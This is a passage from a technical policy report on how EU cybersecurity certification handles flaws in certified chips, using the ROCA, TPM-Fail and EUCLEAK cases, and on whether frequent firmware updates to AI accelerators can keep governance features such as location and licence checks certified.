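Authorities choose the sample by risk, considering the product type, assurance level, vendor, laboratory and certification body. They must tell vendors which products they have chosen and why. They can then have the certification body and laboratory re-assess the product against current threats. At the minimum rate, these checks would reach at most a fifth of certificates in five years, which is enough to discourage carelessness but too few to find most new flaws.

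A flaw can also raise doubts about the laboratory that missed it. If a laboratory or certification body has not followed the rules, the national authority identifies which other certificates may be affected. It can ask a different laboratory to repeat some of the work, and the certification body then decides whether to keep or withdraw each certificate. Vendors must keep a specimen of the certified product for at least five years after the certificate is withdrawn, so investigators can test the same version the original laboratory evaluated.

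Buyers should be able to learn more from newer certification reports about how vendors handle flaws. In December 2025 the European Commission required each report to describe the vendor's procedures for managing and disclosing vulnerabilities, using only information that can be made public. Eurosmart (2025) had argued that certification bodies should not have to summarise these procedures, since vendors could publish them themselves. The Commission's approach has the advantage of putting the description in the same document as the evaluation results.

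### Whether any certificate has been suspended or withdrawn

Public evidence suggests that no certification body had suspended or withdrawn an EUCC certificate over a flaw by mid-2026. In June, ENISA's register held 36 certificates, and its search filter offered "Valid" as the only status. The Dutch certification body TrustCB listed all six of its certificates as "Issued" in *EUCC Certificates* (2025).

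The evidence for later months is weaker because ENISA's longer list from October does not show each certificate's status. The one entry with an "R-01" number, for a contactless chip in the NTAG and MIFARE product family, may have replaced an earlier certificate. The list does not give a reason, so the entry is not evidence of a flaw.

The scheme is so new that a lack of suspensions is weak evidence of how well the procedure works. The STMicroelectronics timing flaw did not test the procedure either, because Chapter VI applies only to products with EUCC certificates and the flawed firmware predates the scheme. Older national schemes have dealt with serious flaws in certified chips, and those cases are a better guide to what happens in practice.

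### The Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software products, has also required vendors to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The vendor must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about such a vulnerability, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. These reports go to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team.

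The two sets of rules overlap only in part:

| Flaw | Cyber Resilience Act report | EUCC report |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable under the certificate, but no known attacks | Not required | Required |
| Exploitable under the certificate, with active attacks | Required within 24 hours | Required without undue delay |
| Residual under the certificate, with active attacks | Required within 24 hours | May not be required |

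The Cyber Resilience Act therefore sets a firm deadline for the most urgent cases, which Chapter VI does not. However, it sets no deadline for the certification body's review, and the report does not go to the certification body, so the vendor still has to inform that body separately.

If attackers are actively exploiting a residual flaw, the vendor should also check the flaw's score. The score could still be correct, since the attackers may be more capable than those the product was certified to resist. But if ordinary criminals are using the attack, the vendor has probably overestimated its difficulty. ENISA intends to align its guidelines with the Cyber Resilience Act, and this would be a useful case to include.

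Most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The Commission can decide which certification schemes vendors may use to show that they comply, according to k-candidate (2025), an online summary of how the Act relates to the EUCC. ENISA has studied how the EUCC could serve this purpose, and its *Documents* page lists a February 2025 annex on the subject.

If the Commission approves the EUCC for this use, suspending a certificate could have more serious consequences. The national authority would have to inform the market surveillance authority, which could question whether the product still complies with the Act. The vendor could reply that a suspended certificate remains valid. The EUCC regulation does not settle that argument, so the Commission should address it in its decision.

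### The proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act

In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act, the 2019 law under which it created the EUCC. The proposal deals mainly with how the EU develops and manages certification schemes. It would normally allow 12 months to develop a new scheme, give ENISA a larger role in maintaining schemes, and let organisations seek certification for their own cybersecurity as well as for their products.

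These changes could make it easier to keep a scheme's technical documents up to date as attacks improve. They would probably have little direct effect on how certification bodies handle an individual flaw, because the rules for that are in the EUCC's own regulation. The Commission amended that regulation in December 2025 without changing Chapter VI or the rules on suspension. The Commission would have to amend it again to add deadlines for reviewing a flaw or a duty to tell buyers when a certificate ends.

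## What happened when certified chips were found to be flawed

Chips certified under the schemes that preceded the EUCC have had several serious flaws, three of them well documented: ROCA in 2017, TPM-Fail in 2019 and EUCLEAK in 2024. In each case, outside researchers without access to the source code extracted secret keys from chips that had passed a Common Criteria evaluation. In two of the cases, most chips already in use could not take a firmware fix. Little is public about what certification bodies then did with the certificates.

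### ROCA: weak keys from a certified library

An RSA key depends on two large secret prime numbers. Their product is public, and the key is safe as long as nobody can work backwards from the product to the primes. The chipmaker Infineon supplied a software library, RSALib, that generated these keys inside its security chips. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that every prime from the library had the same form:

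p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

*M* is a fixed number, the product of the first several primes, and only *k* and *a* are random. For a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, but *k* supplies 37 random bits and *a* supplies 62. The library therefore chose each prime from about 2^99 candidates, a tiny fraction of the primes of that length.

This structure makes the keys easy to recognise. When the public product is divided by M, the remainder is always a power of 65537, which anyone can check in microseconds. The chance that an ordinary 512-bit key passes the check is about 1 in 2^154.

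The structure also makes many keys breakable. Coppersmith's algorithm, from the 1990s, can recover a prime once about half of its bits are known, and each guess at *a* provides enough bits to try it. There are too many possible values of *a* to test, so the researchers replaced *M* with a smaller divisor of *M*. This left far fewer values to guess but still provided enough bits.

An attacker needs only the public key, not physical access to the chip. The table gives the researchers' worst-case cost estimates, and the average cost is half as much.

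| Key length | Time on one processor core | Cost of renting the computers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.93 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
| 2048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 4096 bits | 1.28 billion years | $366 billion |

The work can easily be split among machines, so a thousand cores would break any 2048-bit key within about 51 days. Weeks after the disclosure, the cryptographers Bernstein and Lange suggested that graphics cards might cut the average cost to $2,000 in energy, according to Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017).

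Some of the affected devices had FIPS 140-2 certificates, and some had Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+. The flawed code dated from 2012 or earlier. Infineon probably chose the structure to generate keys faster, and it closely resembles a published method that is safe. The main difference is that the published method picks a random number where Infineon always used 65537. An evaluator could easily have taken the library for a minor variation on a respected design.

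The researchers first noticed odd statistics in large collections of keys exported from the chips, and a laboratory could have run the same test. Nemec and colleagues blame secrecy for the delay in finding the flaw, and report that Infineon supplied the library only as compiled code, even for certification. They also criticise the "knowledge of the product" factor in the attack potential method, which gives a product extra points if its design is hard to obtain. This factor rewards secrecy for slowing attackers down, even though secrecy also slows down researchers who would report a flaw.

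Infineon often stored the library in read-only memory, so most owners could not install a corrected version. They could instead generate keys elsewhere and import them, switch to a less affected key length, or replace the device. Ten of the 41 laptops the researchers examined had TPMs that generated weak keys. The researchers expected organisations to replace whole laptops because replacing only the TPM was impractical.

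### How Estonia kept its identity cards in use

Estonians use their identity cards to log in to public and private services and to sign documents. Each key on a card has a digital certificate, a signed file that links the key to its owner. These files are separate from the chip's security certificate, and the Estonian state could suspend them without involving a certification body.

More than half of Estonia's 1.3 million people had an affected card. The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in early February 2017, but the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) learned of it only on 30 August, from the researchers themselves. Estonia was about to hold municipal elections in which people could vote online with the cards.

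| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early February 2017 | Researchers inform Infineon |
| 20 June 2017 | An Austrian incident report goes to all EU member states |
| 30 August 2017 | Researchers inform RIA |
| Mid-October 2017 | Researchers disclose the flaw publicly |
| 25 October 2017 | RIA releases the card update |
| 3 November 2017 | Estonia suspends the digital certificates of 760,000 cards at midnight |
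| 8 December 2017 | About 327,000 cardholders have updated |
| 1 April 2018 | Date set for revoking the remaining digital certificates |

The Austrian report did not alert Estonia in June, though it should have. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs why. The report named two smart card products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. The products' security certificates lead to two Infineon chip certificates, and more than a hundred other certificates refer to those two. None of these was for Estonia's card, because it used a different Infineon chip with the same library. To find the connection, an official would have had to realise that the library was at fault and then search for every certified chip that contained it.

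RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) acknowledges that both the vendor and the international warning systems had failed Estonia. One reason was that the warning systems were designed for incidents that had already caused harm, not for flaws that nobody had yet exploited.

At first the police, who issue the cards, saw no need to suspend anything. According to RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*, they still held this view when a summary of the research came out, and planned to start updates in November. By early November the government considered the threat real, although it knew of no identity theft. The prime minister linked this change in assessment to news that the flaw affected cards and computers around the world.

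After the suspension, the cards remained valid as physical identification, but owners could not use them to log in to online services or sign documents until they had updated them, as the bank SEB explained to customers in *Eight steps to renew ID-card certificates* (2017). Owners could update from a home computer with a card reader or at a police service point. The bank LHV told customers in *Important information for ID-card users* that cards issued from 25 October onwards needed no update.

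Estonia could respond this way partly through luck. It had introduced remote updates in March 2016 because older digital certificates did not follow the usual format, according to teaching material from the University of Tartu. The cards also contained several cryptographic libraries, so they did not have to rely on the flawed one. RIA believes the damage would have been much worse without these alternatives.

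Technical problems began as soon as updating started on 31 October, and the police extended their opening hours and set up temporary service points in shopping centres. About 18,000 cards could not be updated remotely, according to ERR News' *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely*. By 8 December about 43% of the suspended cards were working again, based on the figures in RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). Another 26,000 people had signed up for Mobile-ID, a phone-based alternative.

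Suspending 760,000 cards seems reasonable, even though no attacker would have broken a key on every one. At the original average cost of about $20,000 per key, that would have cost around $15 billion, but many attackers could have afforded to impersonate one company director or minister, and the cost was likely to fall. Suspension protected everyone immediately, provided that online services checked whether a digital certificate was still valid. In *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, the Estonian technology company Cybernetica notes that services that made this check shut out the vulnerable cards. It also recommends that Estonia depend less on a single form of digital identity.

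### TPM-Fail: a leak that evaluators were supposed to test for

Elliptic-curve signatures, the target of both TPM-Fail and EUCLEAK, have a well-known weak point. For each signature, the chip picks a new secret number k, called a nonce. It then calculates r from k, and calculates s from k, the message digest h and the long-term private key d. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can work out the private key, where N is a public constant:

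d = r^(−1) × (k × s − h) mod N

An attacker can also recover the private key by learning only part of the nonce k for many signatures. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) found that some TPMs signed slightly faster when the nonce began with several zeros. They timed thousands of signatures, kept the fastest ones and used lattice reduction to recover the key from them.

One of these TPMs was an STMicroelectronics chip, an earlier member of the product family that had the timing flaw disclosed in 2026. It was certified to Common Criteria EAL4+ and FIPS 140-2 Level 2. The protection profile for TPMs explicitly requires resistance to timing attacks. The researchers still recovered a key in about 80 minutes from 40,000 signatures, using an ordinary computer on which they had administrator rights. They needed only the 35 fastest signatures for the final calculation.

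The researchers also attacked Intel's TPM, which runs as firmware on a small processor in the computer's chipset. With administrator rights, the attack took 1,248 signatures and about four minutes. They attacked it over a local network too, by timing about 44,000 connections to a server over roughly five hours. These remote experiments were on Intel's TPM, and the attack on the certified STMicroelectronics chip was local, although the paper's conclusion describes a remote attack on a certified TPM.

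The evaluators' failure to catch the flaw is hard to excuse, because the protection profile included the threat and the attack required no special equipment and little more than an hour of measurements. Outsiders cannot tell whether the laboratory omitted this test, ran it with too few signatures or misread the results, because laboratories generally keep their methods and findings confidential. Moghimi and colleagues recommend continuously updating evaluation as attacks improve. That would help with new techniques, but researchers had been publishing timing attacks on signatures for years before this chip was certified in 2018.

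Intel took just over nine months to release a firmware update. STMicroelectronics had a corrected version of its TPM within four months, and the researchers confirmed that it resisted their attack.

### EUCLEAK: fourteen years and about 80 evaluations

Infineon's elliptic-curve code had a subtler flaw. To produce a signature, a chip has to calculate the inverse of the nonce, and Infineon's library did this with the extended Euclidean algorithm. The time each step took depended on the numbers involved. Infineon tried to hide the nonce by first multiplying it by a random number, but that number was apparently only 32 bits long, short enough for an attacker to try every possibility.

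Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, used the chip's electromagnetic emissions to time the steps. He demonstrated the attack first on a smart card made by Feitian and then on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to online accounts. He also found strong evidence of the flaw in newer Infineon chips, including a TPM.

By his count, the flaw went undetected through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations and nearly 30 maintenance decisions between 2010 and 2024. The TPMs had been evaluated at AVA_VAN level 4 and the other chips at level 5.

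An attacker needs physical access to open the device, hold a probe over the chip for a few minutes and then analyse the recordings. Roche's analysis took about 24 hours, and he expected that better software could cut this to under an hour. His basic equipment, including the computer, cost about €10,000. The attacker must repeat the measurements for every key and, if the account also has a password, must steal that too. Roche therefore advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, since logging in without one would be riskier.

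Finding the flaw was much harder than exploiting it. The project took two years, with long breaks, and Roche gave up in the summer of 2023 and returned early the next year. He began with the main elliptic-curve calculation and found no weakness in it. He made progress partly because he could load his own programs and known keys onto the Feitian card, which served as a practice target for the more restricted YubiKey.

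Some developers considered the algorithm safe, and nobody had published this kind of attack on it before. That partly excuses the evaluators' failure, which is more understandable than the one in TPM-Fail. But Roche saw early on that the timing varied, and Infineon's attempt to hide the nonce suggests its engineers knew the calculation was sensitive. The evaluators may have accepted this protection without checking whether 32 bits were enough.

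Infineon had a working fix about three months after Roche reported the flaw. As far as Roche knew, the fix had not been through Common Criteria certification when he published in September 2024, so customers who insisted on a certified Infineon library could choose only among flawed versions. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own, and new YubiKeys have used Yubico's code since May 2024, but existing keys cannot be updated. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group later reproduced the attack on request.

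### What became of the certificates

| Flaw | Vendor informed | Correction | Publication | Devices already in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | February 2017 | Estonian card update, 25 October 2017 | October 2017 | Usually no firmware fix, but owners could replace the keys or the device |
| TPM-Fail (STMicroelectronics) | 15 May 2019 | Verified 12 September 2019 | November 2019 | Firmware patch, or a new chip where patching was not feasible |
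| TPM-Fail (Intel) | 1 February 2019 | 12 November 2019 | November 2019 | Firmware update |
| EUCLEAK | 19 April 2024 | Working by 26 July 2024 | 3 September 2024 | Usually no firmware fix |

The papers on these flaws do not record any certificate being suspended or withdrawn. In Roche's list of Infineon certificates, one chip sold with the RSA library affected by ROCA received five certificates between 2012 and 2020, so the flaw did not end its certification. Four groups of Infineon TPM certificates each have a second certificate and end in 2017. Infineon may have been getting repaired firmware certified, but the list gives no reasons.

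Certification bodies do not have to explain publicly why a certificate ended, so the reasons are hard to learn. Janovsky and colleagues looked for certificates that had lasted less than a year, assuming that nobody would plan such a short period. Of the 43 they found, only two were for products with a catalogued vulnerability. They concluded that vendors usually end certificates early for reasons unrelated to known flaws.

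The STMicroelectronics timing flaw of 2026 led to a new certificate, which was issued before the advisory. In EUCLEAK, the researcher published before the new certification was complete. Vendors can avoid this only by agreeing with researchers on a publication date that leaves the laboratory enough time, but researchers have good reasons to refuse long delays.

### How many certified products have known flaws

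The sec-certs project studied the question across the whole Common Criteria system. Its researchers downloaded the public documents for 5,356 certificates, 1,631 of them active, and used software to match the products to the US National Vulnerability Database, which links each CVE to standard records of the affected products. The software accepted a match if the vendor was identical, the main version numbers agreed and the product names were similar enough.

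It found matching records for 684 certificates, or 13%, and at least one vulnerability for 362, or about 7%. Those 362 products had 3,114 vulnerabilities in total. The 7% is almost certainly too low, because most certified products had no matching record. About half of the products with a record had a known vulnerability, but that share is probably too high for certified products in general, since products tend to enter the database when someone reports a flaw in them.

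About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date. The other 41% were already public, but laboratories did not necessarily overlook them, because a vendor may have patched the certified version without changing the part of the version number that the software compared. The most common weaknesses were memory errors and poor input checking, much the same as in open-source software.

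Maintenance had a mixed record in dealing with these flaws. The researchers read 25 maintenance reports issued after a vulnerability had become public. All of them discussed vulnerabilities in some way, but some of the responses were weak:

- One vendor left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the user guide so that customers would keep it switched off.
- Another fixed three vulnerabilities three years after certification, although all three had been public before the product was certified.
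- Several argued that the flaw lay outside the certified boundary, and gave their reasons only in a confidential impact analysis report.

Two of the researchers checked the software's results for 100 certificates and judged 89% of the matches correct. The software treats the whole product as certified, so it also counts flaws in parts that no laboratory examined. This can be unfair to the laboratory, but most buyers probably assume that the whole product was tested. The evaluation of one certified network camera assumed that attackers could never reach the local network.

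The biggest gap is in smart cards and similar chips, the products most like those in the three cases. Their makers seldom use the CVE system, and the software found only two distinct vulnerabilities among them: ROCA, in 16 certificates, and a flaw in NXP chips, in seven. The researchers therefore left smart cards out of the rest of their analysis. Catalogue entries can also be incomplete. The public entry for EUCLEAK, reproduced by GCVE (2024), names only two Yubico products, with a note that other uses of an Infineon library may be affected. Software that relied on this entry would miss most of the certified chips on Roche's list.

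The project also collects FIPS 140 certificates, but its vulnerability results cover only Common Criteria. For FIPS 140, Janovsky and colleagues cite a smaller 2018 study in which researchers found dangerous random number generator configurations just by reading the published security policies.

### Whether higher assurance levels help

Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether stricter evaluations were associated with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. They used a correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1. A negative value means that stricter evaluations are associated with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities, and zero means no relationship. They measured severity by the average Common Vulnerability Scoring System score.

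| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Scope of configuration management | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Flaw repair procedures | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Stricter evaluation made almost no difference to the number of known flaws. Its link with lower severity is clearer. The researchers call that link strong, but a correlation of −0.35 is moderate at best. It may also reflect the kinds of product that are certified at high levels. A simple device that attackers can reach only in person will tend to have milder flaws whatever its certification level.

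The last row shows that products whose vendors had committed to procedures for repairing flaws unexpectedly had slightly more known vulnerabilities. The paper reports no positive relationships, but its statistical test was designed to detect only negative ones. The higher count is probably because vendors with good procedures find and publish more of their own flaws. If so, the number of CVEs is a poor measure of security, and buyers should not choose a product just because it has none.

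### Did certification fail, or did it make attacks harder?

Certification failed to find these flaws. ROCA was visible in the keys, TPM-Fail was a type of attack the evaluation was supposed to cover, and EUCLEAK went undetected through about 80 evaluations. Repeated evaluations of similar code seem to add less assurance than their number suggests, perhaps because each laboratory relies on earlier results. Janovsky and colleagues also see a conflict of interest, since vendors pay the laboratories that test their products.

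The case that certification makes attacks harder is stronger than this record suggests. Roche, a specialist in attacking secure chips, needed two years to find one weakness, and he could not break the most obvious target. TPM-Fail allows a rough comparison under similar conditions. Attacking the certified STMicroelectronics chip took about 32 times as many signatures and 20 times as long as attacking Intel's firmware TPM. But this compares just two products, and the attack on the certified chip still took only 80 minutes. ROCA is the strongest counterexample, because the attack needed only a public key and certification did nothing to make it harder.

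There is less evidence that certification organised the response. Estonia received its warning about ROCA from the researchers. Roche contacted Infineon and the French and German certification bodies on the same day, and both bodies later met him to discuss the details, but he had to take the initiative.

Certification documents were more useful for tracing who was affected. The TPM-Fail paper identified one vulnerable certificate, and the sec-certs researchers found six by following references between documents. For ROCA, they found 119 certificates that referred to the vulnerable ones. The documents also helped explain a related flaw called Minerva. A certified Atmel library had secure and fast versions of its elliptic-curve functions, and the maker of a smart card built on it had probably used the fast ones by mistake. The library's documentation stated that the fast versions had no protection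 against this kind of attack.

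## How often AI chip firmware changes and what certified governance features would add

Nvidia updated the firmware of one recent AI accelerator, a chip for training and running AI models in data centres, about every two months in its first year. At least half of the releases fixed security flaws. If a vendor certified each security release separately, and each certification took as long as one for a new FIPS 140-3 module, the newest firmware would never have a certificate. Delays are more serious for chips with governance features such as location checks and usage limits, because the chip's owner may be the one trying to defeat those features.

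### The firmware in an AI server

Nvidia's DGX B300 is a server with eight GPUs, the processors that do the AI computing. The GPUs share a tray with several supporting chips, and Nvidia issues one firmware package for the whole tray. The table compares the firmware versions listed in editions 26.05.1 and 26.08.1 of Nvidia's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide*, which are numbered for May and August 2026.

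| Component | What it does | Release 26.05.1 | Release 26.08.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBIOS | Starts the GPU | 97.10.73.00.09 | 97.10.7E.00.03 |
| ERoT | Acts as the root of trust, checking other firmware before it runs | 01.04.0046 | 01.04.0055 |
| HMC | Manages the tray | B3-2602-04.0 | B3-2602-05.0 |
| ConnectX-8 | Connects the tray to the network | 40.48.1126 | 40.48.1132 |
| NVSwitch | Connects the GPUs to each other | 35.2014.4784 | 35.2014.5112 |
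| FPGA | Provides programmable control logic | 1.54 | 1.54 |

Five of the six components, including the root of trust, changed in about three months. Nvidia describes the August changes only as security updates for "potential vulnerabilities", so outsiders cannot tell why the root of trust changed. The server's motherboard has 15 more components with firmware, including a TPM.

Owners cannot update the tray's components one at a time, according to Nvidia's *Known Issues*. To fix the GPU's startup firmware, they also have to install any new code in the package for the switches and network adapters. A certificate that covered only the root of trust would be unaffected, unless the root of trust changed too. But if the certificate covered the whole tray, many packages would contain too many unrelated changes to qualify for the CMVP's CVE route. For example, version 1.5.00 of the tray firmware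 combined fixes for three catalogued vulnerabilities with a fix for a signal timing fault, according to an Nvidia change log.

### What each governance feature depends on

A governance feature works only if the chip starts with genuine firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) outlines how Nvidia's H100 ensures this. Nvidia fuses keys into the GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it checks the firmware's signature and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. The GPU can then issue an attestation, which a protected area of the server's main processor verifies.

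A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a cryptographic challenge from a server at a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, an answer within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 km away. The proof depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. An owner who extracted the key could put it in an ordinary computer near the server and move the chip anywhere.

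A usage limit depends on an accurate count of the chip's operations. The H100 already has counters that could provide this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and they are accessible through firmware interfaces. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner. A licence check depends on the code that verifies the licence and restricts the chip when the licence expires. One proposed scheme would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its performance.

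Attestation depends on the chip recording a fingerprint, or measurement, of its firmware and hardware settings, and on the verifier knowing which measurements to accept. Either can fail without an attack. Before version 1.5.00, the B300's network adapters omitted one measurement from their full report, although a verifier could request it separately. Nvidia warns in an advisory that a permanent repair to faulty memory on H100-generation GPUs changes the measurements, so attestation fails with older drivers. If a licence service shut down every chip that failed attestation, it would shut down some that Nvidia had legitimately repaired. Governance features would therefore need updates for reliability as well as security.

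### Which features could start as firmware updates

| Feature | First version on existing chips | Stronger version in new hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Timed challenges, using the chip's existing security hardware | Location hardware that resists tampering |
| Usage limit | Existing counters, for cooperative owners | Dedicated metering circuits, or a separate processor that monitors the chip |
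| Licence check | A firmware update that requires a valid licence | A hardened security module, or many small off-switches |
| Attestation | Already available on some chips | Attestation that withstands physical attack |

CNAS proposed adding early licence checks to exported chips through firmware updates, particularly for destinations where smuggling is likely. The location check could also come soon. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and maintaining the system, including several dozen servers to send the challenges, would cost less than $1 million over several years.

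Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes firmware as the fastest way to deploy an off-switch but warns that a sophisticated physical attack could defeat it at a single point. Petrie instead proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each new chip. Each block holds a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls with each operation. While the allowance is zero, the block stops an essential part of the chip from working. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area.

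However, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop new hardware with adequate protection, and Ansari adds another four years for the new chips to become sufficiently widespread. Until then, most working governance features would probably be firmware on chips that were not designed for them, and vendors would have to patch that firmware along with the chips' other firmware.

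### How often vendors release security fixes

Nvidia launched the B300's firmware in November 2025 and had released six more versions of the tray firmware by early December 2026. Its change log mentions security fixes for two of the six. An Nvidia bulletin from March 2026 also gives version 1.4 as the fix for a flaw in a controller on the tray, according to VPN Central's *Critical NVIDIA flaws hit Apex, Triton, NeMo, and Megatron-LM* (2026), but the change log for that version does not mention it. Anyone who relies on release notes will therefore undercount security fixes.

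Firmware updates for other parts of the server add to the total. Nvidia's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists security updates for the motherboard's startup firmware, and Nvidia later fixed a catalogued vulnerability in the controller that manages the server remotely.

AMD's security bulletins of February and May 2026 (AMD (2026) and AMD (2026)), which give release dates for each fix, list 19 flaws affecting its current Instinct accelerators. Eight of the 19 involve the AMD Secure Processor, a small processor that handles security functions. AMD issued fixes for one model, the MI300X, in eight releases between August 2024 and September 2025.

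| What the count covers | Period | Security releases | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300, GPU tray | November 2025 to early December 2026 | At least 3 | About 4 months |
| Nvidia B300, whole server | November 2025 to early December 2026 | At least 5 | About 2.5 months |
| AMD MI300X, all fixes | August 2024 to September 2025 | 8 | 59 days |
| AMD MI300X, Secure Processor fixes | August 2024 to April 2025 | 3 | 126 days |

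These counts are not strictly comparable. AMD often delivers fixes through its drivers and software platform, so some of the eight releases may not have changed any firmware. But the two bulletins do not cover every flaw, such as another Secure Processor flaw that AMD (2025) disclosed in August 2025. A security release every 90 days is a reasonable middle estimate for a recent accelerator.

Firmware for older accelerators seems to change less. According to the UAE Cyber Security Council, Nvidia fixed two flaws in its H100-generation eight-GPU boards in March 2025, one of which let an attacker who controlled one management controller take over another. But the H100's startup firmware has the same version number in Nvidia's *Version 25.12.2* (December 2025) and *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* (July 2026). A certificate for a mature chip could therefore stay current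 longer, although governments are likely to care most about the newest chips.

Fixes can also be delayed for reasons other than certification. AMD fixed one Secure Processor flaw in some workstation graphics cards in May 2022 but did not fix it in two Instinct models until September 2025. It then waited until May 2026 to disclose the flaw. AMD released every Instinct fix listed in the May 2026 bulletin at least seven months before disclosure. A laboratory could use such an interval to certify the repaired version before attackers read about the flaw. But customers may put off an update if they don't know it is urgent, and a skilled attacker can compare the old and new code to find what changed.

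### Flaws that firmware can and cannot fix

Confidential computing protects data and code while a processor is using them, even from the operator of the server. Nvidia introduced it for GPUs with the H100 generation, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), and governance proposals rely on the same security hardware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a later security study, describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect.

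A GPU's protection also depends on the server's main processor. In one of Nvidia's confidential computing modes, the GPU works inside a virtual machine that an AMD or Intel processor protects. Academic researchers found that an attacker with physical access may be able to run their own code on the security processor in AMD's server chips. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* classifies the attack as outside the threats that AMD's design covers, but AMD still released firmware mitigations in December 2025. A certificate for the GPU alone would not cover this weakness.

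Flaws in the memory are harder to fix. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, an attack that corrupts a GPU's records of where it stores data and can lead to control of the whole computer. The attack uses Rowhammer, in which rapid, repeated access to memory flips nearby bits. Turning on error correction stopped GPUBreach, but a newer attack, GPUThor, flips enough bits to overwhelm it, according to OSG (2026), a research computing network. New firmware might make such attacks harder, but it cannot change the memory cells that make them possible.

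GPUThor also has no CVE identifier. Under the narrower reading of the CMVP's rules, a vendor could not use the CVE route for a firmware change that made the attack harder, even though the attack is public.

Some firmware cannot be updated. AMD plans no fix for a memory-reading flaw in four MI300-series accelerators because the code is locked at the factory. The company rates the flaw's severity at 1.8 out of 10 and says the affected firmware holds no GPU data an attacker could expose. A serious flaw in the same kind of code would be much worse for a governance feature, and the chip could lose its EUCC certificate.

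Other failures have been easier to correct. According to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301*, misconfigured startup firmware on Nvidia systems could let an attacker set an unsafe level of debug access. The only affected versions it lists are tray firmware up to 1.7.1 on the H100 generation and up to 1.2.0 on the next generation.

### What existing certificates cover

The H100's FIPS 140-3 certificate is at Level 2, which requires a module to show evidence of physical tampering but not to respond to it. That level suits a data centre whose owner wants to protect its own keys, but it offers much less protection against an owner willing to damage a few chips to learn how they work.

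Buyers checking other accelerators should search the official lists for both the accelerator and the security processor, since either could have the certificate. A certificate for the server's TPM does not cover the GPUs.

Common Criteria would suit most governance features better than FIPS 140-3. The security target could include the location or licence check and list the chip's owner as an attacker, and the laboratory would then have to test whether the check resists the owner.

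### How much of the time the newest firmware has a certificate

Suppose a vendor issues a security release every T days, submits each one on the day of release, and receives a certificate L days later. Each release is the newest for T days. It has no certificate for the first L of those days and has one for the remaining T − L. The share of time for which the newest firmware has a certificate is therefore:

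share = (T − L) / T = 1 − L/T

If L is at least T, the next release arrives before the certificate or on the same day, so the share is zero.

| Certification time (L) | Release every 60 days | Release every 90 days | Release every 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 60 days | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| 270 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The repaired STMicroelectronics TPM needed about 60 days in the EU, and 270 days is within the estimated range for a new US module. Neither programme has publicly shown that it can finish within 30 days, although the CMVP's CVE route might.

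When a vendor releases firmware every 90 days and certification takes 270 days, customers who install only certified firmware are always three releases behind. The CMVP's rules could increase that lag, because a revalidation cannot build on one that is still pending. The vendor could then submit only one release every 270 days, and the certified version would be three to five releases behind.

A vendor could raise the share to 100% by holding back each release until it was certified. This would not help anyone, because every customer would then wait L days for the fix.

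### Adding the time to update a fleet

Installing the firmware is quick. Updating a B300 server from the previous release takes about 35 minutes for the motherboard and 11 minutes for the GPU tray if the components update in parallel. An owner who allows an hour for each server and updates 20 at a time could update 1,000 servers in about 50 hours.

Preparation usually takes longer, because owners have to download the firmware manually, test it and move work off each server. The root of trust is especially awkward to update. On the similar B200, a new version takes effect only after someone cuts all power to the server, either by unplugging it or through a remotely controlled power unit, according to Nvidia's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*.

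Some owners are also unsure whether to update at all. A company responsible for GPUs on a financial customer's isolated network asked on Nvidia's developer forum whether it had to install a driver fix that Nvidia published in May 2026 (*NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*). The server maker had told the company to ask Nvidia, but the company had no Nvidia support licence.

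Suppose an owner waits for each release to be certified and then updates its fleet at a steady pace over 30 days, so the average chip waits 15 days after certification. If certification takes L days and releases come every T days, the average share of the fleet running firmware that is both the newest release and certified is 1 − (L + 15)/T, as long as each update finishes before the next release. With a release every 90 days, that share is 50% if certification takes 30 days and 17% if it takes 60.

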